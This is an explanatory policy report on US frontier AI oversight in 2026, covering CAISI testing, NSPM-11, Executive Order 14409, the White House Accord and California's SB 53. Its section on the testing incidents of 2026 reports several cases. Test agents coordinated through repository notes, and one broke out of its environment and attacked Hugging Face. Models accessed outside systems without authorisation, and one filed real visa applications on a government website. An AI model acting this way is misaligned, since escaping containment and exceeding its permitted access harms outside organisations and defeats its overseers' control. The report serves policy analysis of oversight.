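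The plan treats loss of control as a research problem. It notes that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and it recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, CAISI and the National Science Foundation develop better ways to interpret and control AI systems. It also proposes an event at which academics would test systems for "use control" and security flaws. None of these proposals would create a standing test of whether new commercial models can evade their overseers. The plan's evaluations don't cover automated AI research.

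Other items were meant to improve testing. NIST and CAISI would publish guidelines to help agencies evaluate AI systems for their own purposes, and CAISI would hold meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to compare methods. Under the plan, CAISI would also study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, and NIST would remove references to misinformation from its risk framework.

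On biosecurity, the plan goes further than the 2023 order's funding condition on purchases of synthetic DNA. It would extend the condition from the life sciences to every institution that receives federal money for scientific research, require suppliers to verify their customers as well as screen the sequences, and replace voluntary attestation with enforcement. It also recommends that suppliers share data about suspicious customers, because a customer refused by one company could otherwise try another. These recommendations had no effect on laboratories until agencies turned them into funding conditions.

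### What CAISI has tested

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what a model could do. Experts from several agencies took part through the TRAINS Taskforce. A House Science Committee (2026) hearing document says CAISI tests the most advanced foreign models as well as American ones.

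The same NIST announcement included agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before and after a model's release, including in classified settings. The institute had made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, two months before Biden's memorandum, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports. The announcement does not name the models tested in the 40 evaluations or specify how many of the tests concerned hacking, weapons or autonomy, so the total gives little indication of their scope.

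In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Officials also had CAISI take down the announcement of its May agreements, though testing continued inside government.

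CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House forced out a former Anthropic researcher days after he took over in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described a center with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. By then the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

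The centre has stopped publishing reports on particular models but still publishes work on methods, so the Associated Press report that it has stopped publishing its research is only partly right. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments on draft guidance for tests that a computer can run and score. On November 24, 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft on measuring uplift to public comment. Developers and outside testers can use this guidance, but it does not include the results of government tests on any particular model.

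One new test, DualChem, has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a particular kind of molecule. Scale AI developed it with the centre and published it in October 2026. About 30 frontier models averaged roughly 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dual-use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

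DualChem measures how much correct chemistry a model supplies and how appropriately it withholds information. Scale also describes the test as a way to study uplift for novices, but accuracy scores cannot establish uplift without a comparison group of novices who don't have the model.

The centre returned to agents' conduct in October 2026, after a year of incidents. With the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, it issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, and confirming containment before the agent resumes work. NIST presented the document as progress on the Action Plan's recommendation about responding to AI incidents. Guidance under that general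 recommendation therefore already covers part of what the plan's list of evaluations omits, but it applies after something has gone wrong, and developers can ignore it.

### The memorandum of June 2026

Trump left Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, formally in place for more than 16 months. On June 5, 2026, he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and associated guidance under Section 3(f).

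The new memorandum contains no list of dangerous capabilities. It sets requirements for the AI that the "national security enterprise" adopts, meaning the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. Such systems must have four properties, which section 6 defines:

- **Reliability** is performing as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robustness** is keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions.
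- **Steerability** is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action.

An army might use a model to find vehicles in satellite images. The model is reliable if it finds them in clear weather, as specified, and robust if it still finds them through haze or camouflage. It is steerable if its operators can make it pursue the objective they choose, and controllable if they can see that it has started to go wrong and stop it.

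The tests in section 3.3 of Biden's memorandum could cover any frontier model whose developer cooperated, and they measured what someone could do with the model or what it could do alone. Trump's four requirements concern whether systems the government uses will work as intended, so they don't apply to a dangerous model that a company sells only to the public. A model could also meet all four and still be very good at designing nerve agents. Steerability might even make it more useful to a terrorist who obtained a copy.

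The new text is stronger in one respect. It requires controllability, and its definition of that term is close to the opposite of loss of control, a danger that CAISI's 2025 remit omitted. The effect of this requirement depends on how systems are tested. The memorandum gave the NSA and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI systems. It also calls for a test range for national security uses and for research on all four properties.

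The 2026 memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Department and does not mention CAISI. The centre's remit therefore rests on Lutnick's statement and the Action Plan. The NSA and the Department of Energy can still run classified tests of hacking and nuclear capabilities, but the 2024 instructions to do so, with their deadlines and annual reports, no longer apply. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed the same month, separately covers advanced cyber capabilities.

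### Arguments over the change

The White House's *Fact Sheet* defends replacing NSM-25 on the ground that it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single vendors. The first objection presumably refers to provisions such as the voluntary tests for discrimination. It doesn't apply to testing for cyberattacks or chemical weapons, which Trump's Action Plan recommends. The objection about vendors fits the text of Biden's memorandum poorly. Section 4.1 called for simpler contracting to give the government access to a wide range of AI systems, though agencies may not have achieved this.

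A better defence is that the government has more power over developers as a customer than through voluntary testing. Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the government depends on technology it did not build and cannot replicate, so it has to shape the behaviour of the companies that own that technology. Contracts give it a way to do so, because a developer that breaches a contract can lose it, whereas declining a voluntary test carries no legal penalty. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's main policies to become contract requirements.

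Some groups concerned with AI's risks also welcomed the text. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco presents the memorandum as modernising defence and intelligence institutions.

Section 3.3(d) of Biden's memorandum already made agencies responsible for evaluating the systems they considered for national security use, and the institute had no part in those evaluations. Nguyen therefore exaggerates the difference when describing the new approach as bringing testing in-house from a civilian standards body. Trump's memorandum keeps and expands this part of the earlier policy, but drops the instruction to test frontier models for the harm they could do outside government.

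Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policies for national security agencies, particularly in the principle that human commanders stay accountable for AI. His judgment is fair for military use, but it does not apply to section 3.3, which has no equivalent in the new memorandum. He has doubts about implementation, because accountability within the chain of command works only if the people in charge respect outside checks, and he questions whether this White House does.

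Critics also object to the memorandum's priorities. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that the memorandum shifts priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says it gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and sidelines consumer protection and civil rights. The secrecy also affects the capabilities that national security officials do care about. If a classified test finds that a publicly sold model can help attack power stations, the stations' operators may not hear of it.

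The memorandum's contract terms create a further difficulty. Agencies must ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify a system the military depends on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. These terms follow a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

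The rule is reasonable because a commander cannot rely on a system that its vendor might switch off in the middle of an operation. But developers also modify models to fix dangerous behaviour. If Anthropic or OpenAI discovered that a model in military service had begun to deceive its operators, the company would need the government's approval to materially change that system. Controlling the model would then depend as much on how quickly officials could approve the change as on any property of the model.

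## The US order of June 2026 and the accord that followed

On June 2, 2026, three days before he replaced Biden's national security memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order is mostly about defending computer networks against AI-assisted attacks. Section 3 covers AI models themselves, and which models it covers depends only on their hacking capabilities.

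Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the order and the new memorandum as signs of a more cautious policy, after the administration had placed relatively few limits on technology firms. This interpretation fits the order better than the memorandum, which dropped Biden's tests of commercial models.

### What section 3 set up

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until August 1, to create a test and a procedure.

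The test is a classified benchmark that scores models' "advanced cyber capabilities" on a set of tasks. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Pentagon.

The procedure is voluntary for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

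Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks on September 1 and to the public in October. If the NSA designates the model, officials could have it from August 2. The banks would use it in September to look for flaws in their own systems. Under the order, the 30 days end when the partners get access, although Newsday (2026) describes the review as lasting up to a month before public release. The order sets no minimum gap between the partners' access and the public's.

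Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. A developer can therefore decline every step, and the designation alone creates no duty.

The June 2026 order bases its scope on a capability alone. This avoids the main fault of a compute threshold, but developers cannot apply the test themselves. Under the 2023 order, a company could estimate its training compute and tell whether its model was covered. Now it has to ask the NSA, which shares its assessments "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2026 order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined.

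The designation also has a defensive use. Section 2 directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and providers of essential services (for example, a small bank or a hospital in a rural area) obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A model that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for a hospital, so the NSA's label marks a model as both useful and dangerous. The same section created a clearinghouse under the Treasury, in which government and industry coordinate their searches for vulnerabilities, check the findings and distribute patches. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026) likewise explains the 30 days as time for officials to identify and address cybersecurity threats.

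Section 4 tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The crimes it cites already existed.

### Why the order covers only cyber capabilities

Trump had meant to sign an order in late May. A draft that Politico published on May 22 would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Industry objected, as did David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI. Some industry officials pushed for 14 days. Trump postponed the signing because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead. Less than two weeks later, he signed what Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes as a cybersecurity-focused order that gives the government a month of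 access.

The dispute probably did not decide which capabilities the order covers. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identifies two notable differences between the draft and the signed text: the signed text shortens the access period and adds the commerce secretary to the officials consulted. If the draft had also covered biological weapons, the analysis would surely have listed their removal. The drafters had apparently settled on hacking as the capability to cover before the argument in May, which was about how long the government could hold a model.

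Anthropic's Mythos, the model whose working span METR measured at 16 hours, probably influenced that earlier choice. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had recently published a memo called "After Mythos", and Rosen and O'Brien write in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* that the order advances several of the memo's recommendations. This evidence is circumstantial, since the order does not mention Mythos. The overlap with the memo also cannot explain why the order leaves out biology, which IAPS wanted included.

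The list of responsible agencies also suggests that the test would be about hacking. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA all deal with attacks on networks. Section 3 does not name the Department of Energy, which had run the classified nuclear tests under Biden's memorandum.

### The framework the White House kept private

Administration officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on August 4, 2026. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to it but that the administration did not plan to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

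Public information about the accord's contents comes from press accounts and unnamed people familiar with the discussions. The table lists these reported terms separately from those of the published order.

| Point | Executive Order 14409 (published) | August framework (as Nolan reports it) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of danger | Advanced cyber capabilities | "National security risks", with no clear definition |
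| Level of ability | Threshold on a classified benchmark | "State of the art", with no clear definition |
| Open-weight models | No distinction from closed ones | Apparently left out |
| Officials in charge | NSA director determines coverage | A mix of officials reviews the model |
| Stage of the model | Developer can ask during development | As close to launch-ready as possible |
| Length of access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Up to 30 days before release |
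| Developer's own use during review | Not mentioned | Limited, with detailed logs of access |
| Obligation to take part | None | None |

If these accounts are right, the framework is broader than the order in one way and narrower in another. "National security risks" covers more than hacking and could include help with a biological weapon. But a model would also have to be state of the art, so a specialised or slightly older model could fall outside the framework even if it beat every rival at one dangerous task. Without definitions of either term, officials can decide case by case what qualifies, and developers have no text to check those decisions against.

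The reported exclusion of open-weight models is harder to justify. Anyone can download such a model's weights, and its developer cannot recall the copies if the model proves dangerous. A review before release is therefore more useful for an open model than for a closed one, which the company can still restrict or withdraw. Nolan notes that the exclusion also covers the Chinese releases that most worry Washington. That may matter little in practice, since Alibaba and DeepSeek are very unlikely to send unreleased models to the NSA, and American testers can examine the weights once they are public. American open-weight developers might have taken part, and some companies that work with open weights told Nolan they did not know whether they could.

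The limit on a developer's own use of a model during the review comes from an Axios report that Nolan quotes. It would be significant because companies often use new models internally well before they sell them, and the published order has no rule about internal use.

### Objections to the scope

Theo Bearman, a researcher at IAPS, called the focus on hacking "understandable" but wanted the designation to also cover CBRN capabilities and the automation of AI research. He argued that the government would otherwise not see those risks until they materialised. His colleague Joe O'Brien asked the NSA to consider models that a company never intends to release. A company might keep its best model private because selling it would invite misuse, or to speed up its own research with it. The order's 30-day period starts at release, so it would never start for such a model.

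These two requests belong together because a model that automates AI research is most valuable inside the company that built it. If the capability were added to the list but the procedure stayed tied to release, the procedure would miss many important cases.

CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers partly fill the order's gap on weapons, because they still allow tests for biological and chemical dangers. No comparable federal programme is publicly known to test for automated AI research.

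There is a good case for the narrow scope, but the administration has mostly argued for light regulation in general. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September that the United States favours "permissionless innovation", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He described the American approach as the testing with frontier labs, the clearinghouse and existing criminal law.

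The argument for starting with hacking is that it is easier to measure. A model either breaks into a test network or fails to, and a computer can record the result and repeat the test on the next model. Measuring biological uplift takes trials with human participants, which are slow, expensive and hard to interpret. Developers and officials have not agreed on a unit for measuring automated AI research.

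Thirty days' notice also helps more against hacking than against most other dangers. If a new model finds a security flaw in the software that runs a water plant, the vendor may be able to fix it before the model is released. If officials learned that a model could help design a pathogen, they would have no similar fix, and a month is far too short to develop and deliver a vaccine.

These points justify beginning with hacking, but not stopping there. Once the government has a general-purpose model for 30 days, testing its biology capabilities as well takes relatively little extra work, and the result could at least persuade the developer to strengthen its safeguards. A measurable standard is also less useful when its threshold is secret, because officials can apply it consistently but outsiders can't check whether they do.

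The Congressional Research Service identified three ways the framework might leave gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. Bearman also worried about the length of the review, because outside evaluators working with AI companies had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time they were given. He wanted qualified third parties to share the testing, since section 3 leaves the benchmark entirely to government staff. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse.

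### Secrecy and the fear of hidden licensing

Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on September 9, 2026, asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for national security, but wanted the standards, requirements, structure and operating details made public. They argued that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own rules, and that sharing it only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

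Their distinction is sensible. If the benchmark's contents were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile state could learn which attacks the NSA takes most seriously. Neither reason for secrecy applies to the rule on open-weight models or to the question of whether biology counts.

Other critics suspected the voluntary scheme would work as a licence. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that also signed the letter, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Conner's title likewise describes a "de facto AI model licensing system".

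Section 3(c) only partly answers them. It prevents officials from reading the order as authority for a licence, but it does not limit their other powers. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and the Pentagon had earlier designated the same company a supply-chain risk. A developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model will know about both episodes. Still, authorities can refuse a licence, whereas nothing published or reported about the framework gives reviewers the power to block a release.

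The objections conflict. Adding weapons and AI research to the test, as IAPS proposes, would give officials more grounds to pressure a developer, which is what Thierer fears. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of frontier models, offered one way to reconcile them. She wanted a civilian agency to do the work, where people could see and question it.

### The testing incidents of 2026

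While officials were designing a review of how models could help hackers, several companies found that their own models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. Nobody had told the models to attack those organisations.

The most serious known case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face. Nolan summarises an account from an August conference, in which two OpenAI security researchers, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, traced the case back to early May. Agents were working on security tasks in an evaluation of an unreleased model. When they struggled under the normal constraints, they began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes became a kind of message board, where agents shared partial results and divided up the work. Over the summer, an agent broke out of the testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force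 met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then accessed outside systems without authorisation. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes after Irregular, a company running a security evaluation, misconfigured the test environment and gave the model internet access. Irregular stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox, the sealed environment in which testers run risky software.

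What a regulator should require depends on how the model got out of its test environment. If a tester left the environment open, better engineering would prevent many repeats. If the agent broke out of a closed environment, it has shown that it can defeat containment. But in both situations the model went on to act against a real organisation once it could reach one, so fixing the environment would remove the opportunity without changing the model's tendency to act on it.

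*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another Anthropic case, in which a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

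No benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities would have caught that behaviour, because submitting a public web form takes almost no technical skill. The visa case was a failure of propensity, not of the capability that Order 14409 measures.

The order's review procedure is also poorly timed. The OpenAI agents began coordinating while the model was still under internal evaluation, but the reported framework steers companies towards submitting models that are nearly ready to launch. A government review at that stage would start after the riskiest tests. The companies' own reports were often late too. CNA found that OpenAI and others disclosed some breakouts weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

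### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. In later statements, the White House lists xAI as SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the voluntary commitments of July 2023, did not sign.

The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

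- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring and controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

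The first layer names "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It also commits companies to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

That last phrase closely fits the summer's incidents, including both the visa applications and the intrusion at Hugging Face, because unintended access need not involve skill or damage. It also addresses a model's conduct, while Order 14409 addresses only its abilities. But the word "unintended" leaves a gap. If a criminal tells a model to break into a bank and the model obeys, the user intended the access, so the accord's general promise to monitor cybersecurity would have to cover that case.

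| Subject | Executive Order 14409, section 3 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber capability | Yes | Yes |
| Biological threats | No | Yes |
| Chemical threats | No | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | No | Not named |
| Models entering systems on their own | No | Yes |
| Self-replication | No | Not named |
| Deception of overseers | No | Not named |
| Automated AI research | No | Not named |
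| Persuasion and manipulation | No | Not named |

The words "areas like" leave the list open, and "alignment" could include a model deceiving its overseers. A model that copied itself to someone else's server would presumably be accessing a system in an unintended way, but one that copied itself within its developer's own network might not be. Automated AI research and persuasion are the clearest omissions. A company could let a model run most of its research without involving any of the listed subjects.

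The accord reaches further than the order in one respect, because it applies during training. It therefore covers models months before anyone plans to release them, including those a company keeps for internal use. If the companies honor it, the accord addresses part of O'Brien's concern about internal models.

The external auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A company with weak controls could therefore pass if they work as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, so two companies' audits may not be comparable. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, which could narrow the differences.

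The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a significant positive step that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to several layers of audit and review. The accord states that it may later make sense to turn the measures into law.

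On December 3, officials met the six companies and set deadlines for these promises. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Hiring an auditor is easy to verify but provides no information about a model by itself, and Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

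The December statement describes the controls as covering "critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). It no longer names chemical threats, though "including" leaves room for them, and it replaces "unintended ways" with "unexpected ways". The second change could matter because a company that already knows its test agents sometimes get onto the internet may expect it to happen again, even if it doesn't intend it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that the participants also discussed AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography and repeated the government's view that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

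### A federal definition of "super intelligence"

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House presented as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". The order directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in future communications.

For now, the new name doesn't change anyone's obligations. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" (SI) keeps the existing statutory definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. An email spam filter fits that definition. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for an AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, so the federal term doesn't distinguish the most dangerous systems from ordinary software.

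The order also gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a statutory definition. That period ended on November 28, and the White House had apparently published no proposal by early December. A definition based on what a system can do could limit a future law to the models that need testing. If Congress changed the term but kept the old definition, a law restricting "super intelligence" would also apply to spam filters.

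### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force on October 4, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His vice chairs are Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Hegseth are members. Sacks, whose objections had helped delay the June order, takes part from outside government.

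The White House released few details when Trump launched the force, so accounts of its charter come from the press. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter covers AI risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services, biosecurity and the water supply. Unlike the June order, which had a capability to measure, the charter lists things to protect. That list can cover dangers from any kind of model, but it doesn't identify which models to test.

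The charter also raises the question of whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. Such a duty would be a large change, since the June order and the accord both avoid compulsion. The force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation.

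The members formally adopted the charter at their first official meeting, on October 15 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Counted from that day, the report is due around February 12, 2027. The members also agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last subject comes closer to loss of control than anything in the June order, although the study may not lead to a rule. A White House account of the meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules.

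Incident reporting has become the force's most concrete work. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the force's leaders announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. They warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" but cited no penalty. Michael is designing a channel for companies to alert officials to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards).

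On November 12, members discussed progress on national standards for such reports. They also considered how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Much of the existing protection for companies that share information about digital threats comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is due to expire in December 2026.

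A reporting system of this kind would partly make up for the narrowness of the June order. Officials do not have to predict which capability will cause trouble if they hear promptly about whatever went wrong, and the visa case shows that the surprises can be mundane. But reports arrive after the event, and a channel for breaches and hacks would miss developments that involve no incident, such as a company handing more and more of its research to a model that does the work well.

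Democrats doubted that a task force could replace enforceable safeguards. Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or mainly publicity. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, so the task force's report will reach a Congress already asking for the same information.

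The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It targets foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. Like section 4 of the June order, that focus suits cases in which a person uses AI as a tool. It fits the testing incidents less well, because the main federal hacking offences require someone to act knowingly or intentionally, and prosecutors would struggle to show that a developer intended a break-in that its agent started.

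## State laws on catastrophic risk and the bills in Congress

The federal directives of 2026 depend on companies agreeing to take part. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws, backed by fines, that require developers of the largest models to publish how they handle catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create similar duties nationwide and override much of what the states have done.

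Each of these texts defines "catastrophic risk" by an amount of harm and a few ways in which a model could cause it. None contains a list of dangerous capabilities like the one from 2023. A capability that can't plausibly lead to that much harm in one of those ways is outside the definition.

### California's definition

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk has to meet all of these conditions:

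- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- It comes from a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
- The model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
- The harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

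For crimes other than cyberattack, the test is whether the conduct would be criminal if a human had committed it. This test does not require deciding whether a model can have criminal intent, the question that makes the 2026 testing incidents difficult for federal prosecutors.

The words "development, storage, use" extend the definition to models that a company never releases. Executive Order 14409 doesn't cover those models because its review period is tied to release.

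The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It also excludes information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which works as a rough uplift test. Because other foundation models don't count as sources, a developer can't excuse its model's nerve agent recipe by showing that a rival's chatbot already provides it.

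The single-incident condition could be hard to apply. Suppose a model runs a ransomware campaign that costs 40 hospitals $50 million each, or $2 billion in total. The loss exceeds the $1 billion threshold if a court treats the campaign as one incident, but not if it treats the attack on each hospital as a separate incident.

A "large frontier developer", meaning one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must publish and comply with a framework describing how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The company therefore writes its own capability list, within the limits of the state's definition, and the company rather than the state decides how much skill in biology or hacking is too much.

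Earlier versions of the bill gave officials more discretion. One version set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage and let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Amendments then merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, according to another analysis by the committee. The final law has a lower casualty threshold than the earlier version, but it no longer treats capabilities separately from the harm they might cause.

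### Hacking and biology models

The most surprising gap in California's definition is hacking under human direction. The weapons clause covers CBRN weapons but not cyber weapons, and the clause on cyberattacks applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang has a model write malware and directs each step of the attack, neither clause seems to fit, even if the attack does $5 billion in damage. The legislature's findings list AI-enabled hacking as a concern, so the omission may be a drafting error. The definition therefore misses the main danger that Order 14409 addresses.

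The weapons clause also leaves out models trained only on genomes, however much they could help someone design a virus. SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which are trained on a broad data set, produce general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The 2023 order set a much lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

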